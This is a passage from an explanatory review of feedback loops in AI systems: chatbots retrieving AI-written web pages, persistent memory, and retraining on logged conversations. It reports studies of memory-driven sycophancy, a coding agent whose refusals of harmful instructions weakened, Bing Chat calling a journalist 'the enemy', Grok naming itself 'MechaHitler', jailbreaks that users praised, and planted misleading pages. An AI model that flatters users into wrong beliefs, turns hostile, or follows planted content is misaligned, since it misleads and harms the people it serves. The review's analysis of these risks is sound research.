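Ranking and citation each increased the share of AI-generated pages. When half the pool was AI-generated, the rankers raised that share to 68% or 76% of the top ten, and the share was higher again among the pages the answering model cited. However, the experiment covers only part of the feedback loop, because the added pages were rewrites of the original web pages and none came from the system's earlier answers.

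### Why accuracy hides the change

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a second model checked the pages against the known answers and classified 66.8% of the AI-generated pages as correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. A page that combines several sources has more chances to include the right answer, so replacing originals with such pages need not reduce accuracy, and monitoring only the share of correct answers would not reveal a problem.

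The system loses independent evidence. By the last round, about eight of the top ten pages were rewrites of the same ten originals. Suppose one original gives the wrong date for an event and four rewrites repeat it. The system then retrieves five pages that agree, although only one person made the claim. Accuracy stays the same as long as the original pages are mostly right, but an error in them becomes harder to notice.

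Chen and colleagues' results show how this can make mistakes permanent. In the early rounds, the top five documents often included a correct one even when the model answered wrongly, so a later attempt could still succeed. By the tenth round, the documents for wrongly answered questions almost never contained the right answer. The overall score was stable because the model kept getting the same questions wrong, and fewer than 1% of all questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

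Accuracy is even less useful for questions with no single right answer, such as which restaurant to try or which video games are the best. The range of answers matters more for these questions, and a system can lose that range without giving a wrong answer.

### When answers converge

Druck and Smith measured this loss of range. They gave a model a question and at least five web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it, and had the model write ten answers. The same model then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. Druck and Smith call these articles self-authored references. They used 1,019 questions and three designs:

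- In Replace All, ten rounds long, new self-authored articles replace every source in each round.
- In Replace One, 20 rounds long, a self-authored article replaces one original source per round until no originals remain.
- In Search, 30 rounds long, each new article joins a pool with the originals, and a search tool picks the ten most relevant excerpts.

The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same things. For more general questions, they used a model to compare ten pairs of answers and required every pair to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles. In a control run with no self-authored articles, the answers did not collapse and varied only as much as random sampling would produce.

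| Design | Model | Comparison questions collapsed at end | General questions collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 95% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 98% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 69% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 77% | 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 83% |

Gemini's lower figures may be partly due to chance, since most differences between models are within the margin of error. The models also started from different web pages.

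Chance and copying together can produce this result. Suppose half of a model's answers about the best video games mention a particular title. An article based on one randomly chosen answer has a 50% chance of including it. If it does, the next ten answers are more likely to mention the title, and so is the next article. If it doesn't, the title becomes rarer. Repeating this pushes each title towards appearing in every answer or in none. In one run, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none by round 10. When Druck and Smith ran a question about the best streamers on the site Twitch nine times, different names survived each time. (Training a model repeatedly on its own output can cause a similar loss, known as model collapse.)

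In Replace One, 23% of comparison questions had already collapsed after one self-authored article had replaced a source, compared with 29% in Replace All, where every source was self-authored.

### Whether a model favours its own writing

Druck and Smith found that just after the first self-authored article appeared, the model cited 38.9% of the self-authored articles, 9.4% of the AI-generated original pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Being based on the model's own answer therefore mattered much more than being AI-generated, which made little difference.

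Higher quality does not fully explain why GPT-5.2 cited its own articles more often than the originals. The model rated every source on eight qualities and gave its own articles higher marks on most, especially for answering the question directly. Among sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the originals. A regression that accounted for all eight ratings put the advantage of self-authorship at 26 percentage points.

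This is weaker evidence of self-preference than it seems, because a self-authored article is an expanded answer to the same question the model is about to answer again, and it draws on the same sources. The original AI-generated pages did not have this advantage. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot tell whether content or style explains the model's preference, and they did not test whether it would cite another model's article just as often. If it would, the cause is the close fit between article and question, and articles from any chatbot could narrow the answers of all chatbots.

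The simulations also leave out publication by humans, which Druck and Smith say would add too many free parameters. On the real web, people and many models keep publishing new pages on popular questions, which could slow or prevent the collapse. In the Replace One runs with GPT-5.2 Chat, nearly 40% of the starting sources for comparison questions were already AI-generated, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. So the share of AI-generated pages among ChatGPT's sources in January 2026 had not by itself made its answers uniform.

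Both authors work for Graphite, which helps companies attract customers through search engines and chatbots. A finding that one article can change a chatbot's answer is useful to Graphite's business. They have published their raw data, so others can check the results.

### Two chatbots that read about themselves

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot with web search that used the internal name Sydney, on 7 February 2023, according to a timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024). Three days later, the journalist Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that a user had tricked the chatbot into revealing confidential information. When a reporter from Tom's Hardware asked about an Ars Technica article on this weakness, Bing Chat called the article "a hoax" by someone who wanted to harm the chatbot.

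On 14 February, Edwards published a second article, about how the chatbot responded to the first. An extract in beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* describes the chatbot finding and analysing news coverage of itself. Harrison Dupré reports in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that the chatbot's response to the second article described Edwards as "the culprit and the enemy". Bing Chat's outputs had led to articles that, within days, led to further outputs about the same journalist. But people drove each step by writing about the chatbot and then asking it about the coverage.

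In July 2025, the loop occurred with less prompting from a user. A few days after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The name soon became a meme. In an explanation published on 15 July and quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme about Grok's own posts. The user had not mentioned the earlier incident.

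xAI described a related problem with the question "What do you think?" Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's view. This is only partly feedback. Musk's own posts are not outputs of the model, so relying on them does not close a loop, but a search for Grok's previously stated opinions would. xAI responded to both problems by changing Grok's prompts. That altered how the model used the web but left the pages where they were, available to any other chatbot that searches for them.

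### Pages that someone plants on purpose

Outsiders can also publish pages in the hope that a chatbot will retrieve them. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that promote AI-generated lists ranking their own brand first, and warn that people with worse motives could spread false information in the same way. If a company publishes such a page because a chatbot left out its brand, the chatbot's earlier answer has helped to cause its later input.

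Yu and colleagues tested a crude version of this with pages that were fluent but deliberately misleading. When such pages made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled about 19% of the top ten results with BM25 and less than 0.1% with the language-model ranker. The answering model hardly ever cited them, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues did not test pages written by skilled attackers, who would presumably do better.

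A search system could filter out AI-generated pages or choose sources that differ from one another, but neither is a complete remedy. Detectors miss some machine-written text, and Druck and Smith's results suggest that even one missed article can matter. A filter would also let through an article that a person wrote after asking a chatbot what to say.

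## How stored memory carries feedback from one session to the next

Persistent memory, the text that software saves from earlier sessions, usually influences only one user's answers, while a web page can influence the answers thousands of people get. But memory acts faster. If a user praises a reply today, a saved note about it can shape the replies they get tomorrow.

### How assistants write and use memories

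*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into three steps. The software extracts short pieces of text from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user returns, and formats them for the model's input.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which collects useful details from past chats. The 2026 version keeps a summary up to date, for example by revising a note about an upcoming trip once the trip is over.

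Anthropic's chatbot Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours. It now saves short files while the user is still chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

| | ChatGPT, current version | Claude, current version |
|---|---|---|
| When the software writes | In the background, from many chats | During the chat |
| Who chooses what to save | The model, or a user who asks | The model, or a user who asks |
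| Form | One summary, updated continually | Short files, one per topic |
| What the user can inspect | A summary that may omit details | Every file |

Google's chatbot Gemini also lets users type in facts or ask it to remember them, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

The software must then choose which memories to add to the input. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many assistants insert the whole list at the start of each conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT is more selective and looks for personal details when they are likely to improve a response. It can also use them to write web searches, for example by adding a user's diet to a restaurant query. A single memory can therefore change which documents the model reads as well as how it replies.

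These systems have become more useful. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

### Who decides what to save

ChatGPT creates most saved memories without an explicit request from the user. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message that contained a request such as "remember" or "save". OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* nevertheless describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember".

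Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share of unprompted entries, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies searched for keywords, so they could miss requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and the true share may be somewhat lower. Both also examined the older kind of memory, which consists of separate notes. Users have even less say in what a background process saves, because it runs without waiting for requests.

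Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of unprompted entries came directly from what the user had said. But short entries can leave out important circumstances. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT sometimes recorded temporary symptoms as lasting traits. For example, a week of bad sleep might be stored as insomnia.

### Learning without new weights

Let M_t be a user's stored memory when they send message q_t. The software selects some entries, S(q_t, M_t), and the model draws its reply y_t from

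p_θ(y | q_t, S(q_t, M_t)).

The user then reacts in some way, r_t, and the software updates the memory:

M_{t+1} = W(M_t, q_t, y_t, r_t).

The weights θ stay the same, but the stored memory M_t changes, so the same question can get a different answer next week. The difference can depend on how the user reacted to earlier answers, which makes this a form of learning. Unlike a change to the weights, this learning affects only conversations that include the memory. Deleting the memory restores the model's original probabilities for any question.

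Much of what assistants store is not feedback. A note that a user is vegetarian would exist whatever the model had said before. A note that the user liked an encouraging reply exists only because the model gave one. The second kind can create a loop:

1. A user shares a weak short story, and the model calls it wonderful.
2. The user writes, "Thanks, that really helps."
3. The software saves the entry "prefers encouragement".
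4. A week later, the user shares another story. The model reads the entry and praises this story too.
5. The user thanks it again, and the software keeps the entry or makes it stronger.

The entry may be wrong from the start, because the user might have been just as grateful for frank criticism. Once the entry is stored, the user rarely sees frank criticism, so the software gets little evidence that the entry is wrong.

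Suppose users have no preference between encouraging and frank replies, and the software records the style of the first reply each user thanks it for. If 30% of first replies are encouraging and 70% are frank, 30% of users get the entry "prefers encouragement" and 70% get "prefers frank criticism". Later replies follow the entry, and each user's continued thanks seem to confirm it, although the two groups are identical.

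*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for unsafe changes in memory, gives a medical example. A user confirms that caffeine relieved a headache, and the assistant stores this as a lesson for later advice. Quick relief is weak evidence that more caffeine will be good for the user.

Users do not always approve of personalised replies, and the loop can weaken when they don't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, and some of the answers used their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer these answers, and they gave lower ratings to more aggressive personalisation. Automated judges favoured the memory-based answers more often than the users did, so a company that relied on such judges to improve its memory system could strengthen a loop that its users do not want.

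### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training alone can cause it, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, so to isolate memory's effect, it is useful to compare the same model with and without memory.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, who made 90 queries each on average. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had written from those conversations.

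| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt may explain part of this, because it included an instruction to personalise the reply whenever it contained the profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. GPT-5.1's results show that memory does not always make a model more sycophantic.

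Bensal and colleagues tested whether memory can make a model abandon a correct answer. They generated conversations in which a simulated user stated a plausible misconception and later asked the model a related question. They measured how often a model that was right without any history switched to the user's wrong option. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it read the whole earlier conversation. It switched 41.2% of the time with memories from Mem0, a popular memory product, and 18.1% of the time with memories from Zep, a competitor. On science and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4% with every product. This difference could arise because a model treats a stored moral opinion as a preference to respect.

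Much of the problem arises when the software writes the memory. Mem0 saves mostly what the user said, so the user's side of an argument can return in the next session without the assistant's objections. The later switching rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken moral view, and still 42.1% when it had argued against that view. The rate fell sharply, to 6.9%, only when the user had admitted the mistake.

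Correct memories also influence the model's answers. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, Mem0's entries led the model to the right answer in 86.7% of moral cases and 37.8% of scientific ones.

Reading the whole conversation is not always safer than reading extracted memories. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B factual questions for which an earlier conversation pointed to a wrong answer. The model gave a sycophantic answer 27.4% of the time without the conversation and 44.7% with it. In a separate test, placing one natural-sounding but mistaken memory before each question raised the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 24.3% to 52.3%.

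Pulipaka and colleagues report even higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median was 97% on tests of sycophancy and 53% on tests of whether memories intrude on unrelated topics. But they had searched for the combinations of memories and questions that most reliably caused failures. The results show that nearly every model can fail this way, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

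None of these experiments let a user respond to the changed replies over several sessions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with a randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days. For one group the chatbot had no personal information, for another it had summaries of their earlier sessions, and for a third it had a profile from a survey. Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions from it. Ratings of its competence and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so without a comparison group, the effect of repeated use could have been mistaken for an effect of memory.

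The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot had memory, rising by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the group without personal information. This could form another loop, in which more personal replies lead people to disclose more, giving the chatbot more to store in memory. However, the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Participants' own reports of how much they disclosed did not differ between the groups.

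### Agents that copy their own past work

An agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools, and it can store records of its own work. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes tools that let agents create, read, update and delete memory files across conversations. Such records can help a lot, as they did for the customer-service agent that Tablan and colleagues tested.

Agents tend to follow the past examples they retrieve, including bad ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this "experience-following" and identifies two resulting problems. In error propagation, an agent copies a past mistake and may store the new mistake as another example. In misaligned experience replay, it follows a record that is a poor guide to the current task.

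Suppose an agent fails 10% of tasks when it follows a correct record and 60% when it follows a wrong one. It consults one random record from the previous round for each task and saves every result. If e_t is the share of wrong records, then

e_{t+1} = 0.6 · e_t + 0.1 · (1 − e_t).

The failure rate settles at 20%, twice that of an agent with only correct records. If a check removes 80% of the wrong results before the agent saves them, the rate settles at about 11%. An imperfect check can be enough because each mistake it catches also prevents later copies of that mistake.

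Selective storage also helps real agents. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* reports an average gain of 10 percentage points over simpler policies across three agents with different tasks when the software chose which records to add and delete.

An agent can learn harmful behavior even from a memory that contains only successful results, if the measure of success leaves out safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and saved strategies from them. Afterwards, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The paper suggests that agents may follow simple rules that were associated with past success. For example, an agent that earned good ratings by granting refunds might start to grant them to everyone.

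### Playbooks that agents rewrite

Some agents store general advice instead of individual cases. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls a collection of this advice a playbook. The agent attempts a task, reflects on what worked, and edits the playbook it will read next time.

Repeated editing can destroy useful detail. If each rewrite keeps 95% of the details, only 36% remain after 20 rewrites (0.95²⁰). The loss can also be sudden. In one case study, a model that had to rewrite all its notes at each step eventually replaced them with a much shorter summary, and its performance dropped sharply. *Agentic Context Engineering* calls this "context collapse". It also describes a "brevity bias", the tendency of repeated rewriting to produce short, generic advice. Its own method adds strategies to a playbook and organises them over time, so that the playbook can grow without losing earlier content.

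*RIZZ* (2026) points out that a playbook rule that helps with one kind of task may hurt performance on another. It therefore keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task and requires evidence from several kinds before treating a rule as general.

### How well the remedies work

Visible memory entries let users correct mistakes. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that a correction to one topic applies to every later conversation. This works well for a wrong job title but less well for an entry like "prefers encouragement", which looks harmless and which the user may believe. Correction is also harder in ChatGPT, because its summary can omit details that still affect replies.

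Deleting a conversation may not delete what the software stored from it. In Claude's older system, deleted conversations dropped out of the daily summary, according to Anthropic's August 2026 version of the same help page. In the current system, the entries remain until the user deletes them separately. OpenAI likewise tells users to delete both the saved memory and the original chat. For information from a connected app, Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app.

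Expiry removes old facts but may leave in place the entries that cause feedback loops. Some organisations that use Claude set a retention period, and the software deletes any entry that is not updated within it. This would remove an entry about a forgotten project but keep a preference that the software updates after each grateful reply.

Agents can limit what they store to verified outcomes when a reliable check exists, such as a test that shows whether code runs. Personal advice rarely has such a check. A user's thanks show that they liked the advice, but not that it was good.

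Another remedy is to separate facts from preferences. Xiang and colleagues distinguish the two when they describe memory, and they test whether a model uses each only where it applies. A user's preference for short answers can reasonably affect the length of a reply, but their fondness for a city isn't evidence that the city is a capital. The software could label each entry as a fact or a preference, although it may still label a user's mistaken belief as a fact.

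Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0 that address this confusion. They measured switching on the moral dilemmas and used a separate test to check whether the system still recalled useful information.

| Version | Switched to the user's wrong view | Correct on recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mere opinions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included when writing memories | 20.3% | 75.2% |
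| Summary of the conversation instead of extracted notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries did best, but Bensal and colleagues do not recommend them as a finished replacement, because their version cannot reconcile new information with old summaries. Including the assistant's replies also often led the software to record the user's mistake and the assistant's correction as a single contradictory opinion held by the user. A better system would record whether each statement came from the user or the assistant.

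Recording sources also matters for security, because text from untrusted web pages, emails or tools can enter memory and affect later sessions, even when the model never opens the original source in those sessions. *MemEvoBench* includes tests of this kind, in which faulty tool outputs have contaminated memories of past work.

Deleting a memory entry also will not undo its effect on the weights of a model that has already trained on it. OpenAI says it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

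## How logged conversations become training signals

When a company trains a new model on logged conversations, the reactions of past users affect the answers that every later user gets. Several steps lie between a conversation and the new weights, and each of them affects which reactions count:

1. The company collects conversations, as far as its rules and users' settings allow.
2. It filters them, for example to remove personal details.
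3. Software or human reviewers look for signs of how the user received each answer.
4. They turn those signs into a score, a pair of better and worse answers, or a corrected answer.
5. The company trains a new model, or a new version of the current one.
6. It tests and releases the result, and users react to the new answers.

### Which conversations a company may use

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). OpenAI sets out its rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic in *Is my data used for model training?*, Google in *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and GitHub in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which covers the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

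| Product | Does the company train on personal chats? | What a thumbs rating or other feedback can add | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, unless the user opts out | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Temporary chats; business accounts by default |
| Claude | If the user allows it; chats flagged for safety review may also train safety models | The whole conversation, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years | Incognito chats |
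| Gemini | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | The last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off | Temporary chats |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since April 2026, unless the user opts out | The rating | Business and Enterprise accounts |

Gemini's Keep Activity setting is on by default for adults, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Meta may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features, according to the company's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025, amended March 2026).

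These rules already bias the sample. By default, a student who corrects ChatGPT on a personal account contributes training data, but a lawyer who does so on a firm's business account does not. ChatGPT users who have opted out contribute only the conversations they rate, which are probably the ones they felt strongly about.

Companies also remove or separate personal information. Anthropic detaches feedback from the user's identity and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but Anthropic cannot tell from the feedback data whether someone who praised an answer later complained about it.

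### Finding the feedback

The five kinds of reply that Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguish offer different things for training:

| Type | Example | What it offers for training |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great job!" | Support for the answer as it stands |
| Rephrasing | The same request in other words | A sign of failure and a clearer request |
| Error pointed out, no correction | "That's wrong" | A sign of failure only |
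| Error pointed out, with correction | "That's wrong, use metric units" | Part of a better answer |
| Request for clarification | "What does the second step mean?" | Something the answer left out |

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in a much larger WildChat sample. It classified 26.5% of all user messages, and 83% of those after the fifth turn, as new attempts that included feedback. Only 1.25% were praise.

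Users who got what they wanted have often left by the fifth turn, so the people still writing are disproportionately those with something to fix. The high share in later turns therefore does not mean that most answers fail. Liu and colleagues' LMSYS conversations also came from a set that earlier researchers had labelled for feedback.

Much of this feedback is hard for software to recognise. Liu and colleagues gave the labelling task, with worked examples, to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It recognised 69% of the cases in short excerpts where the last message always contained feedback. In complete conversations, it found only 36%, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

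GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy on complete conversations was 41.6%. A program that labelled every message as feedback would have scored higher, because well over half of the messages contained some. Two of the researchers agreed far more often, so the signs are mostly clear to a careful human reader. A newer and larger model would probably do better, but a company that relies on automatic labels needs to check them against human ones.

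Even genuine praise can be a misleading training signal. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. From reading the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Training that rewards every praised answer would also reward these answers to jailbreaks. WildChat looked better in one respect, since the requests that led to praise there were on average the best written.

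### From a reaction to a training example

A score is the simplest training signal. A method called KTO trains a model on answers marked good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. It uses only that mark, so "that's wrong" and "that's wrong, use metric units" have the same effect.

A preference pair can use more of what the user wrote. In Jin and colleagues' first method, a model rewrites the disappointing answer in light of the user's complaint. The rewrite, y⁺, becomes the preferred answer and the original, y⁻, the rejected one. A method called direct preference optimisation then trains the new model π to increase

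log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

Here x is the conversation so far, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how sharply training responds to each pair. The term in square brackets starts at zero and grows as the model being trained becomes more likely than the starting model to produce the rewrite and less likely to produce the original. Jin and colleagues also add to x a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from past conversations.

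Their second method works without a user complaint. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model (a separate model that scores answers) uses the same kind of summary to pick the best and worst for that user. This extends training to the many requests that nobody commented on, but it relies on the reward model's estimate of what the user would like.

The remaining option, supervised fine-tuning, is to train the model directly to reproduce a better answer. Human reviewers at Google suggest better answers for some Gemini chats. Researchers usually have a language model write the better answers because it is cheaper.

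### How much the users' words add

Liu and colleagues tested whether using the content of users' complaints makes training more effective. They took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the original request alone or from both the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

The complaints helped on short questions but hurt on longer ones. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints and 6.38 when it had not. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, Vicuna scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. It had scored 26.0 before this training, so training with the complaints made it slightly worse. Across both models and both sources of conversations, the complaints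 raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely. Simply rewarding praised answers and penalising criticised ones, using KTO, barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score to between 21 and 24.

Jin and colleagues report much larger gains for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Their comparison with rewrites made without the user's feedback shows where the gains came from:

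| Test | Before training | Trained on rewrites made without feedback | Trained on rewrites made with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers to WildChat users | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Arena-Hard score | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

On the first test, training without the users' feedback accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points, and the feedback added the other 5.7. On the two standard tests, the feedback added about one point or less. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because in both a model improved a lot by training on better answers, and the users' comments helped much less or even made it worse.

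The comments helped the model fit its answers to individual people, which is where they should help most. Ten human judges also preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time. But Jin and colleagues did not want to train on ChatGPT's text, so they replaced its answers with Llama's. Some complaints may therefore not match the answers that Llama had to fix.

Filtering mattered more than the comments. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored below the original. The model gained 23.4 points on their user-based tests with this filter and 2.5 without it. So it learned mostly from feedback that led to rewrites the reward models scored well.

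Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to be more selective about what each comment should change. Their method, SLIFT, splits a user's message into parts and sorts them into three groups:

- "Fix" covers anything a good answer to the original request needed, such as a factual correction.
- "Spec" covers reasonable extras, such as an analogy from cooking, that suit some occasions.
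- "Null" covers anything that gives no reliable lesson, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Specs train a second component, which reads each finished answer and decides whether to recommend a change. Nulls are ignored. In a collection of real conversations, the model Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the conversation parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null, so most of what users wrote was unsuitable as a rule for everyone.

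SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 on MemoryBench, a test in which a language model plays the user. Training on real users' feedback brought smaller gains. The larger Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, while its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. When Li and colleagues trained the default behaviour on both Fixes and Specs, the instruction-following score fell from 69.7% to 67.6%, which supports keeping the two separate.

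Real feedback is also less informative than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific and actionable, and identified a problem. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97.0% of tasks and real users on 50.4%. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate what a company can learn from its logs. One of Jin and colleagues' results, a rise from 26.5% to 31.8% on reasoning tests, probably does too, because a program simulated the users who pointed out the mistakes.

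### Whose reactions the log contains

A log records reactions only to the answers the model gave. If a model never gives short answers to legal questions, its logs can't show whether users would have liked them. Most users don't react even to the answers they see.

In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that Amazon employees ask about topics such as expenses and leave. Users gave explicit negative feedback in 0.9% of conversations with a single question and 2.65% of longer ones, but automated graders judged that the assistant had failed on 22% of users' goals. The feedback rates count conversations and the failure rate counts goals, but together they suggest that most failures produced no explicit complaint.

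A standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which gives more weight to reactions that were unlikely to enter the log. Suppose the log holds N answers, and r_i is the reaction to answer y_i, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The estimated approval rate of a new model is

V = (1/N) Σ r_i · π_new(y_i | x_i) / ( π_old(y_i | x_i) · ρ(x_i) ),

where the sum covers only the answers that users rated. The probability that a user in situation x_i leaves a rating is ρ(x_i), and π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give that answer.

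Take first the case where the model stays the same, so the two model probabilities cancel. Suppose 500 beginners and 500 programmers each receive an answer:

| Group | Satisfied | Leave a rating | Ratings | Positive ratings | Weight of each rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 90% | 2% | 10 | 9 | 1 / 0.02 = 50 |
| Programmers | 50% | 10% | 50 | 25 | 1 / 0.10 = 10 |

The raw approval rate is 57% (34 of 60) because programmers left most of the ratings. The weighted estimate is (9 × 50 + 25 × 10) / 1,000 = 70%, the true rate across both groups.

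The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within a group are equally likely to leave a rating. Suppose half of a group is satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied members and 3% of the dissatisfied ones leave ratings. Only a quarter of the ratings are then positive, and weighting them all by the group's average response rate of 2% leaves estimated satisfaction at 25% instead of 50%. To fix this, the company would need to ask a random sample of users what they thought and get most of them to reply.

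Correcting for which answers users saw is even harder with language models. If a new model makes each of the 200 tokens in an answer just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 7.3 times as likely (1.01²⁰⁰). A few heavily weighted answers can then dominate the estimate. If the old model could never have produced an answer, reweighting the logs can't make up for the missing data.

### Coding tools that retrain within hours

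A company can avoid part of this problem by releasing each new version quickly and collecting reactions to it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that their training method needs reactions to the current version's suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

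They illustrate the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

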